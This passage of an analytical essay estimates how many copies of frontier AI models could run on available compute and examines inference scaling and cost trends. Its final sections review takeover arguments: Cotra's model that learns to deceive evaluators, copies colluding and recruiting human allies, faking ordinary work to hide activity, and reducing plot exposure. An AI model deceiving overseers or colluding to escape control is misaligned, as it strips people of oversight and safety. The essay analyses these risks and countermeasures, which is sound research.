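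At a more realistic 30 percent of peak, the same chips could run about 100,000 copies at that speed. A model that used far fewer of its parameters for each token would ease the problem, as would the smaller models that Dean expects later in 2027. The forecast assumes 2 trillion parameters by the last quarter of that year, when running the copies would take only about 25 percent of the 4-bit peak.

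### How *AI 2027*'s inputs compare with 2026 data

Dean's forecast of the world's AI chips has held up well, though it may have been slightly low. Dean expected the world to have AI chips equivalent to 18 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips at that point and estimates that they made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. At Dean's rating of 2.5 H100s per chip for this generation, the world total would be about 21 million H100 equivalents.

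Dean assumed that the total would grow 2.25-fold a year. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022. Growth has slowed, and Epoch AI's most recent annual figure is 2.6-fold. If the total grew at that rate in 2026, it would reach about 55 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, compared with Dean's 40 million.

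Sales of new chips are closer to Dean's forecast, which expected them to grow 2.3-fold in 2026 and 2.4-fold in 2027. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 as equal to 2 million H100s, about a third of what Dean's forecast implies for the whole industry in an average quarter that year.

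Dean's forecast was also fairly accurate for the leading company. Dean forecast that it would have an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Denain and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had 1.1 million that autumn. Dean expected the leader's capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew around fourfold. Dean projected a compute bill of $40 billion for 2026, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic was spending at close to that annual rate in the third quarter.

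AI companies' share of the world's chips is also growing, as forecast. Dean estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 11 percent at the end of 2024 and projected that they would use over 40 percent by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts their combined share for 2025 at 20 to 30 percent.

Dean's forecast of training runs looks much worse. Dean projected that the leading company would finish a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026, which is eight times the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. Someone may have done a larger run in secret, but the projected 10-trillion-parameter model came from extrapolating this growth, and GPT-5 seems to be at least thirty times smaller than that model. Copies of a smaller model are cheaper, but they are copies of a different system from the one Dean had in mind.

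The custom inference chip is also still speculative. It would have more than twice the memory bandwidth of the GB200 for the same computing power. If the company had to use GB200s for the whole 6 percent, it would have 44 percent of the bandwidth Dean assumed for early 2027 and could run roughly half as many copies at a given speed.

### Counting the world's chips

Epoch AI's more recent estimates cover all the chips that could run a model, whoever owns them. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated how many tokens per second the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model that uses 32 billion of its one trillion parameters for each token.

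The answer depends mostly on how much text each request contains:

- with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, 20 billion output tokens a second
- with 25,000 tokens of input, 6 billion
- with 128,000 tokens of input, 500 million

Epoch AI required every user to get at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, the chips could serve about 570 million streams with short requests, 170 million with medium ones and 14 million with long ones.

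To get these numbers, Epoch AI modelled how long the chips need for arithmetic and for moving data, then fitted the model to 111 measured runs from SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, the chips reached 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30 percent of their rated bandwidth. This lowered the estimated total for short requests from 36 billion tokens a second to 20 billion.

The figure for long requests is probably too low for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools. Epoch AI assumes that the chips process all 128,000 input tokens again for every 1,000 tokens they generate. An agent usually adds a little to text that the system has already processed and saved. In a separate calculation of coding agents' costs, Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of input tokens come from saved text.

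*Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the capacity to run a fixed model grows 3.4-fold a year. Jason Li of Epoch AI later developed a measure aimed more directly at this question, the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index includes these factors because a new chip can improve inference much more than its raw speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

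Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with chip sales and estimated that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold. Computing power, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of it could support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. An estimate that counts only H100-equivalents of arithmetic misses this improvement and would be too low by a factor of three after two such years. However, one year of data is weak evidence of a trend, and part of the gain may come from a one-time switch to better-connected chips.

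Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents could run in 2027. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye convert projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 into a number of GB300-equivalent chips. They then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run, where an agent is one continuous session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

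An agent can work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee. Li and Bye therefore estimate that these agents could work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million people, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion people. Li and Bye calculate the 1.9 billion from their central estimate of the hardware, so a larger chip supply or an even cheaper model would raise it, although Stewart (2026) presents it as an upper bound in *The Epoch Brief*.

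Some of that hardware may be delayed because companies need data centres and power to run the chips. It could also be hard to pay for. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the compute served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so either prices will fall a long way or many of the agents will have no paying work.

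A few months earlier, Epoch AI had worried about the opposite in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, which found that token use was growing about tenfold a year, around three times as fast as capacity. If that continues, customers will use the new chips as quickly as companies install them. Both articles acknowledge that the data on demand is poor.

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of hardware explains much of the spread. Dean's 600,000 copies run on 6 percent of one company's capacity, and that company has about 15 percent of the world's. Scaling up to all the world's chips gives about 67 million copies, well within Li and Bye's range of 33 to 171 million. The two estimates looked a hundredfold apart but are compatible, though the match is partly luck because the speeds and models differ.

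Which hardware to count depends on the question. The training cluster is a reasonable minimum for the first days after a run. A company whose AI could do any remote job would probably soon outgrow that cluster, because it could use the revenue to outbid other customers for rented chips. The world total is an upper limit, and no single actor controls close to that much today.

Estimates also differ by a factor of more than a hundred in how many tokens they equate to a day of human work. Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute come to 48,000 in an eight-hour day, while the high end of the METR range is 8 million. By Aschenbrenner's conversion, OpenAI's output in 2025 equalled the thinking of about 130 million people. OpenAI did not have a workforce that size, so either the conversion is wrong or the tokens did not produce comparable work.

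The estimates also differ on whether the model can do the work at all, and multiplying by a larger number of copies doesn't settle that. Karnofsky, Amodei and Aschenbrenner define the future system they describe as one that matches or exceeds human professionals. Dean assumes superhuman programmers from the first quarter of 2027. Denain and colleagues count workers only on tasks that the models can already perform, and point out that the models can't do some tasks however many tokens they use. Li and Bye compare hours and leave the quality of the work open.

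In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A hundred million sessions of these models would do an enormous amount of programming, mathematics and research, but they would not yet replace a hundred million employees. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of performance on mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Once a model meets the standard, the number of copies companies can afford should therefore grow much faster than the supply of chips.

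| Estimate | Hardware counted | What one copy or worker needs | Number | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, Cold Takes, 2022 | One future training run of 10^30 FLOP | 10^14 FLOP/s | 300 million copy-years | Human-level by assumption |
| Davidson | GPT-4's training cluster | 10 tokens a second | 300,000 copies | That of GPT-4 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A company's future inference fleet | 100 tokens a minute | Perhaps 100 million human-equivalents | Human-level by assumption |
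| Amodei, 2024 | A training cluster of about 2027 | 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions of copies | Expert-level by assumption |
| Dean, 2025 | 6% of the leading company's capacity in 2027 | 230 to 430 tokens a second | 300,000 to 600,000 copies | Superhuman at coding, later at everything |
| Denain and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI's inference fleet in 2025 | 240,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) | Only tasks GPT-5 can do |
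| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The world's GB200 and GB300 chips, end of 2025 | 35 tokens a second | 14 to 570 million streams | That of Kimi K2.6 |
| Li and Bye, 2026 | Chips from memory shipped 2025 to 2027 | One continuous agent session | 33 to 171 million agents; 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro | That of 2026 models |

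## Does inference scaling close the gap?

Most estimates of how many copies of a model could run assume that the model's ability is fixed once training ends. Since OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, developers have also improved results through inference scaling, which means letting a model use more compute on each task. Using a hundred times as much compute on a task costs about a hundred times as much. If future progress comes mainly from inference scaling, the gap between training and inference costs will shrink.

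### Moving compute between training and inference

A developer can often reach the same performance by using more compute for training and less for inference, or the reverse. Overtraining, which means training a small model on extra text as DeepSeek did with V3, shifts compute towards training. Distilling a large model into a smaller one and pruning weights that contribute little have the same effect.

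Other methods shift compute towards inference. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps, which lets them break a problem down and correct mistakes before answering. With repeated sampling, a model attempts a problem many times and the user keeps one attempt that passes a check, such as a program that passes its tests. With search, a model explores many possible next steps and their consequences before choosing one. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord gives the example of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with search.

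In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how far developers could push each method while keeping performance the same. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, a 2024 article by Ege Erdil, reproduces their estimates in powers of ten. As multiples, they are:

| Method | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
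|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | 16 times more | 5 times less |
| Pruning | About 10 times more | About 10 times less |
| Tree search | 40 times less | 40 times more |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 10 times less | 28 times more |

Villalobos and Atkinson had no figure for chains of reasoning. As a rule of thumb, they expected each method to cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Developers can combine methods to extend the range of the trade-off, but every method eventually stops working. Tree search, for example, offers almost no trade-off once a model is close to perfect play.

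*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) measured the exchange rate with newer models, including reasoning models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent, while the best trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The article reports this as a 25-fold difference (1.4 powers of ten), but the token counts differ by a factor of only about 14.

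The difference in inference compute is probably smaller still, because models trained with less compute tend to have fewer parameters. If both groups had the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, the models with a tenth of the training compute would be about a third of the size. Generating fourteen times as many tokens would then take only four or five times as much compute. The training figures for most closed models are estimates, so the true rate could be well above or below this.

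Ruiloba Portilla also found that, in every half-year period, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens. Newer models could generally use more tokens before this happened, but the gain from each increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

The exchange rate also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and used nine times as much compute to train the larger one. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, an easier test of AI agents, the smaller model gained more. On the hardest tasks, which matter most for both takeover and proliferation, extra inference therefore seems to be a poor substitute for training.

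### Fewer copies and a higher first price

In February 2025, Ord set out what inference scaling could mean for AI governance in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, and he revised the argument that October. The original essay gives the rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. By this rule, a hundredfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about a 25-fold increase in pre-training compute.

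Suppose a developer reaches a new level of ability by using a hundred times as much inference on each task. The training cluster is no larger than before, so it can do only a hundredth as many tasks at once as it could if pre-training alone had produced the same ability. Ord applies this to Amodei's estimate that a training cluster could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Instead of two million copies, the cluster could run only 20,000 at those speeds, or it could run all two million at between a tenth of human speed and full human speed.

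The better description depends on the method. With repeated sampling, a single task can occupy a hundred streams at once, while with long reasoning the number of streams stays the same and each takes a hundred times as long to finish. The total work is the same in both cases.

Ord's hundredfold correction shouldn't be applied to every estimate. Epoch AI's median of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI in 2025 already counts GPT-5's reasoning tokens, at least in its task-based half, so dividing it by a hundred would partly double-count them. The correction applies to estimates like Amodei's, which assume a level of ability without specifying how many tokens it takes.

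The first human-level systems could also be very expensive to run. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Ord compares a system that does human-level work for a dollar an hour with one that needs 10,000 times as much inference and costs $10,000 an hour. Companies would rush to use the cheap system but mostly ignore the expensive one at first. An expensive system could therefore give researchers and governments time to study human-level AI before it became common, and how quickly prices fell would determine when it spread.

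Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, looked for signs of this in METR's data. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a software task takes a human when the model completes it half the time. Ord divided the cost of reaching a horizon by its length to get an hourly cost. At their cheapest, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Longer tasks cost more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 reached $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

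Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising. He also notes that METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of o1, so the real costs could be several times lower. Dividing a model's budget by its horizon also overstates the cost of a typical hour. To reach its full horizon, a model needs a budget large enough for the longest tasks it can solve, and many of those take longer than the horizon itself. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, based on the tokens it actually uses, was only $1 to $10 for work that takes a human an hour.

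### Why developers keep running costs down

A company that expects to run a model heavily has good reason to use more compute to train it. Epoch AI illustrates this with a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute by nine-tenths, the developer can use 10 units for each. Users get the same performance, and total compute falls from 101 units to 20.

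More generally, suppose that raising training compute by β powers of ten lets the developer cut inference compute by α powers of ten. The total is lowest when training gets this share of it:

- training share = α / (α + β)

With an even exchange rate, training should get half. At Ruiloba Portilla's reported rate of 1.4 to 1, it should get 58 percent. The best plan would spend ten times as much on training or inference as on the other only if the exchange rate were about ten to one.

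OpenAI's figures fit this prediction only if research counts as training. The company used about 44 percent of its compute for inference in 2025, which is close to an even split. But at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a year of that inference would take about seven times as much compute as the largest known training run. Most of the remaining compute went to experiments and other research, which can also make models cheaper to run. Erdil acknowledges that inference could come to dominate if developers have already used every available way to make it cheaper.

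In a later article, Epoch AI turns the trade-off into a formula for how much useful work AI can do, where T is training compute and I is inference compute:

- output is proportional to I × T^c

The formula follows from two assumptions. The first is that running twice as many copies of the same model doubles the output, so output is proportional to I. The second is that a developer who divides training compute by x can keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by x^c, so output is also proportional to T^c. One power of ten of training compute can therefore replace c powers of ten of inference compute. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

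If c is 1, doubling either training or inference compute doubles the output. Doubling both quadruples it, because the developer has twice the hardware for running the model and gets twice as much work from each chip. A developer who trains on a cluster ten times as large for the same length of time, and then uses that cluster for inference, gets a hundred times the output. In Ord's scenario, by contrast, training compute stays constant and only inference compute grows.

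Epoch AI expects the relationship to hold over only a few powers of ten. It also applies only to work that both models can do, since running more copies of a weaker model doesn't help if none of them can perform a necessary step.

### How fast prices fall

A new ability that is expensive at first may not stay expensive for long. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. For matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell 40-fold a year. These figures use the price per token, so they don't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models generate.

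*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on three benchmarks. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. The evidence for software engineering is much weaker than for science and mathematics, because there are only 13 data points and the margin of error includes no improvement.

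Over the same period, the cost of achieving the best available score rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Higher spending on inference was associated with about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond, and with much less of the progress on the mathematics and software benchmarks. So Ord was right that the best results were becoming more expensive, but inference scaling was far from the only source of progress.

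Newer estimates of the decline at a fixed level of performance are higher than Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. Epoch AI estimates 13-fold a year, and Ruiloba Portilla finds a median of 73-fold for a broad index of benchmarks, though that figure is unstable. Weighting the results by their precision gives 32,000-fold, and dropping a single performance level from that calculation reduces it to 27-fold.

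Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to Ord and gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Training on a stronger model's reasoning helps a small model reach the same answers cheaply, and developers have trained models to reason more briefly.

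If prices fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year, a hundredfold extra cost disappears in two to three years. But part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, which don't help an existing cluster run more copies. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms, a category that includes distillation and better training data. At that rate, a fixed cluster would take about four years to make up for a hundredfold increase in inference per task. The world as a whole would take less than two years if its capacity to run agents also kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured in 2026.

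There may be a limit to how small a capable model can get. Epoch AI's reply to Ord notes that heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle and do better on benchmarks than on other work, so the falling price of a given benchmark score may overstate how quickly real work gets cheaper.

### Reinforcement learning counts on both sides

Reinforcement learning makes inference part of training, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and generating those attempts is ordinary inference. Generating a token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes roughly 6, so generation accounts for about a quarter of the arithmetic. If generation runs at a quarter of the efficiency of training, it takes more than half of the chip time. Attempts that the developer generates but doesn't train on increase that share.

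For Grok 4, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord estimates the post-training at roughly 10^26 FLOP, while an even split of Epoch AI's total would give 2.5 × 10^26. This extra compute widens the gap in one respect, since training requires more compute but the model is no larger. If the run takes no longer, the developer needs twice as many chips and can afterwards run twice as many copies. But reinforcement learning also trains models to use longer chains of reasoning, so each copy may take longer to finish a task.

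Ord argues that reinforcement learning is an extremely inefficient way to use compute. As Epoch AI recounts, the argument starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

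The cost of scaling reinforcement learning hardly mattered while it was a tiny part of the training budget. Once it accounts for half, as it reportedly did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. According to Epoch AI's review of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the developers who said early that year that they could keep scaling reinforcement learning at the current pace for only another year or two.

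The evidence for the factor of 10,000 is weak, however. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. Epoch AI also cites an experiment in which a better reinforcement learning algorithm more than doubled the slope, though with far less compute than o1 used. Developers have had two years since o1 to improve their methods, so the o1 chart is a poor guide to current training.

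Developers can also use expensive reasoning as training data. AlphaGo Zero improved by playing 25,000 games with search, training its network to predict the moves that search had found, and repeating the process with the improved network. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification. The developer pays for the search during training, and the final network keeps much of the benefit without searching. If this worked as well for language models, it would turn inference costs back into training costs and widen the gap again. Ord points out that no developer had publicly shown it working on that scale by October 2025. Outside fields such as mathematics and programming, language models also lack anything as simple as the result of a Go game to correct their mistakes.

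### Rules based on training compute

Inference scaling weakens laws that use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below both thresholds, that performs like one trained with 10^27 when given 10,000 times more inference. Few people could afford this for every task, but someone with a handful of important tasks might. The plateaus Ruiloba Portilla found make such a large jump unlikely from longer reasoning alone, but that analysis leaves out repeated sampling, which has the widest range of any method in the 2023 estimates. Ord still considers the thresholds useful because the most capable models will probably need a lot of training compute as well. He suggests adding a lower threshold for models trained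 to use heavy inference, or testing what models can do with a large inference budget. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to account for inference compute.

### Cost per task in 2026

Prices from 2026 reflect both forces. In June, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model on its Intelligence Index, cost $3.25 per task. Five weeks later, the company reported that Claude Opus 5 matched Fable 5's score for 26 percent less (Artificial Analysis, *Opus 5*, 2026).

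Claude Fable 5.1 then set a higher score in September, at $3.76 per task. It generated about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5, and Artificial Analysis calculated that it would have cost $5.16 if Anthropic hadn't cut the price of rereading saved text. About a week later, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 at about 40 percent of the cost, or roughly $1.50 per task. The best score therefore cost less in September than a lower score had in June. Three months is too short to establish a trend, and revisions to the index make the comparison approximate, but these results show no sign of the 3-fold to 18-fold yearly rise that Gundlach and colleagues found up to 2025.

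Users can also avoid much of the cost of inference scaling by accepting slightly worse results. Fable 5.1 uses 11 times as many tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, and its score rises from 58 to 66. The final step up to the highest setting raises the score from 65 to 66 and adds $1.04 per task. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports a larger price difference on an index of business tasks, where Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro but cost $3.48 per task, compared with $0.03.

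Falling prices have affected the cost of any existing ability more than inference scaling has, but inference scaling had the larger effect on the cost of the best available results until late 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. That is near the bottom of the range for growth in the cost of a top score, so the gap between training and inference costs probably narrowed at the frontier during that period. A new system could still be scarce and expensive for its first year or two, which would delay its developer in running huge numbers of copies.

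But even a hundredfold increase in inference per task would leave a large gap. At Fable 5.1's price, the estimated $490 million cost of training Grok 4 would pay for about 130 million tasks, or about 1.3 million after such an increase.

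## How does the number of copies enter the case for AI takeover?

Holden Karnofsky used his estimate of 300 million copies to argue, in a 2022 post on Cold Takes, that AI systems could defeat all of humanity without being smarter than people, because they could rival the human population in number and work together.

### Karnofsky's argument

The argument has six premises. Only the one about numbers depends directly on training being far more expensive than inference.

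| Premise | Does it need the gap between training and inference costs? |
|---|---|
| 1. An AI can do almost anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. | No |
| 2. The computing power that trained it can run several hundred million copies for about a year. | Yes |
| 3. The copies coordinate to overthrow humanity. | No, though copies of one model may find it easier to coordinate |
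| 4. They earn money, rent or buy more hardware and become more numerous still. | Partly: each copy has to earn more than it costs to run, whatever the training cost |
| 5. Some of them gain control of property where people can't shut them down. | Partly: cheap inference lets a large population fit into a small space |
| 6. A population with human skills, and with numbers and resources comparable to humanity's, can defeat it. | No |

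Several hundred million copies would be over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Each might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, engineer or trader. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine the same number of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet. He thinks anyone who would worry about them should also worry about AIs without bodies.

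He asks readers to suppose that the copies turn on humanity, "for some weird reason", and to consider what would happen next. He doesn't defend this premise or estimate its probability, so the post is only about what misaligned AIs could do.

### Arguments that rely less on numbers

Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* is based on how capable an AI system could be. As Karnofsky summarizes it, a system with "cognitive superpowers" could design better AI, break into software around the world, manipulate people, build up wealth and develop weapons that overpower armies. It could also plan well enough to delay a takeover attempt until nobody could detect or stop it. One copy of such a system might be enough, so the cost of running a second hardly matters. But Bostrom has to assume far greater ability than Karnofsky does in his own argument.

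Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), gives a reason why the copies might turn on people. In her story, a fictional company called Magma trains a model called Alex using human feedback on a wide range of tasks:

- Training makes Alex a good planner that understands how people train and evaluate it.
- Human evaluators make mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns a higher reward than doing what they want. Training strengthens the deception, while Alex continues to look safe in tests.
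- Magma deploys many copies to do research. They change the world so quickly that people lose track of what the copies are doing and can no longer correct them.
- Seizing control then serves almost any goal Alex might have better than obedience does, including the goal of getting high rewards.

If Magma caught a failed attempt and penalized it, Cotra expects that the penalty would mostly teach Alex to be more patient.

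Cotra thinks takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training keeps working as models grow, and companies take only basic precautions against takeover. She uses the assumptions about racing and weak precautions as a starting point for discussion, not as predictions. Alex's copies only have to do so much of the world's research that people can't follow it. They don't have to outnumber humanity, and far fewer than 300 million would be enough.

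Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't expect the number of copies needed for a takeover to be much of an obstacle. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that computers usually do a task on a huge scale soon after they can do it at all. Raising and training a person takes decades, but a company can copy a trained model in minutes. They therefore expect that once AIs are capable enough for a million copies to take over, a million copies will soon be running.

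By one estimate, about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025. That may be too low, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was generating 220 million tokens a second that autumn, enough for more than 4 million copies at 50 tokens a second each.

Their point about speed is strongest for models that are cheap to run. A system that depended on heavy inference scaling could take years to reach the equivalent of a million copies.

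### A million copies with one set of values

Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project, counts all copies of a model as one mind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in September 2025, he said he expects one to five companies to dominate, each running its best one to three models in about a million copies. By his count, that would be only about ten minds, and if they were superintelligent, their values would decide almost everything.

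Expensive training limits the number of different frontier models, and cheap inference allows a huge number of copies of each.

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they share whatever tendencies training gave them. Human conspirators have to find people who agree with them, and any recruit might report the plot. A copy could also predict fairly well what another would do in the same situation. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares this to two criminals who know each other so well that they can give matching details of a false alibi without rehearsing.

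Shared weights also make failures correlated. Suppose that each of ten independently trained models has a 10 percent chance of having dangerous goals. The chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, while the chance that at least one does is 65 percent. For ten copies of a single model, both chances are 10 percent. Copies are therefore less likely to include any dangerous AI but far more likely to all be dangerous, which makes them the riskier choice if a takeover requires most of the AIs to take part. Models from different companies probably fall between independent models and copies, because the companies use similar data and methods.

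Correlation between copies' behaviour also helps the people overseeing them. A test that exposes bad behaviour in one copy is evidence about all of them, and a developer who finds a flaw can replace every copy with a corrected model.

But identical weights don't guarantee a common purpose, and they are most dangerous when every copy wants the same outcome for the world. Kokotajlo distinguishes an AI that cares only about its score in the current training episode from one with long-term goals, which he finds much scarier. A million copies that each want a high score on their own task have no shared goal, and one might expose another if that earned a reward. Copies with different instructions may also behave quite differently, since one that audits accounts sees different information from one that writes software.

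### Could people switch them off?

The copies would run on servers that people own, which Karnofsky accepts is a real weakness. If everyone realized what the AIs were doing, people could attack or shut down the few places that house most of the servers.

He replies that the AIs would mostly behave well until they had somewhere safe to operate. They might use money, threats or promises of good treatment after a takeover to recruit human allies, who could rent servers in their own names. The AIs might also use security holes to make a company's systems show ordinary work while the copies did something else. If they operated drones and other weapons by then, they could defend territory or make a deal with a government.

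Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which most citizens don't attack the government until they see a real chance of winning.

Every step towards a safe site carries a risk of discovery, and having more copies can increase it. If each copy in a plot has a one-in-a-million chance per day of exposing it, a plot among 1,000 copies has a 0.1 percent chance of exposure each day. With a million copies, the chance is 63 percent. A large population would therefore be less likely to be discovered if most copies were left out of the plan until the last moment, which is easier if they would all join without persuasion.

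A government could also provide the safe site. A state that sees advanced AI as a military asset has good reason to keep it in a hardened facility with its own power supply, and rivalry with other states would make it reluctant to turn the system off. A few thousand copies working on weapons there could be more dangerous than millions answering customers' questions. So Karnofsky's conclusion could hold even without his hundreds of millions of copies.

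### Would other AIs keep them in check?

If many companies and governments have their own AIs, a misaligned group of AIs might meet resistance from the rest. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable answer to many fears about new military technology. But if AIs in general have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, he thinks the outcome depends on how the total numbers and resources of AIs compare with those of humans.

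*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises a similar worry about *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book expressing the hope that a variety of AIs will recreate the checks and balances of the US constitution. The AIs could restrain one another and still act as an unchecked government towards people.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the case in more detail in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of their book's supplement. AIs could respect each other's property without respecting anyone else's, much as people don't consider it theft when a farmer takes a hen's eggs. They might also be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a new AI to represent their combined interests. People would lack the skill to take part in such deals safely.

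The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic about law and social pressure. Joe Carlsmith replies in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* that Hanson takes too much for granted, because the incentives that now protect people from violence may not hold once AIs have most of the hard power.

Collusion is not inevitable. It is easiest among a few similar participants who can communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and succeed even if some refuse to join. Developers can make it harder by training models separately, rewarding some for finding faults in others' work, restricting communication, and designing the system so that a single honest report ruins the plan. Two AIs with unrelated goals might both gain from removing humans and dividing the world between them, but either might also do better by siding with humans, as long as humans still have something to offer.

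Copies of one model are a poor basis for such a system because they are about as similar as participants can be. A developer who uses one copy to monitor another is relying on the two not to cooperate. A separately trained monitor is more independent but may be less capable. In the world Kokotajlo describes, with about ten frontier models, the developer also has few monitors to choose from.

### From copies to power

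Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether capable AI would gain so much power. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet (Thompson 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence doesn't automatically bring it. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, they think institutions, incentives and regulation do most to determine safety.

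On this view, a hundred million copies with no authority to spend money or operate machinery would have little power. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend auditing AI systems, monitoring them as they work, and giving each one only the access it needs, a standard practice in computer security.

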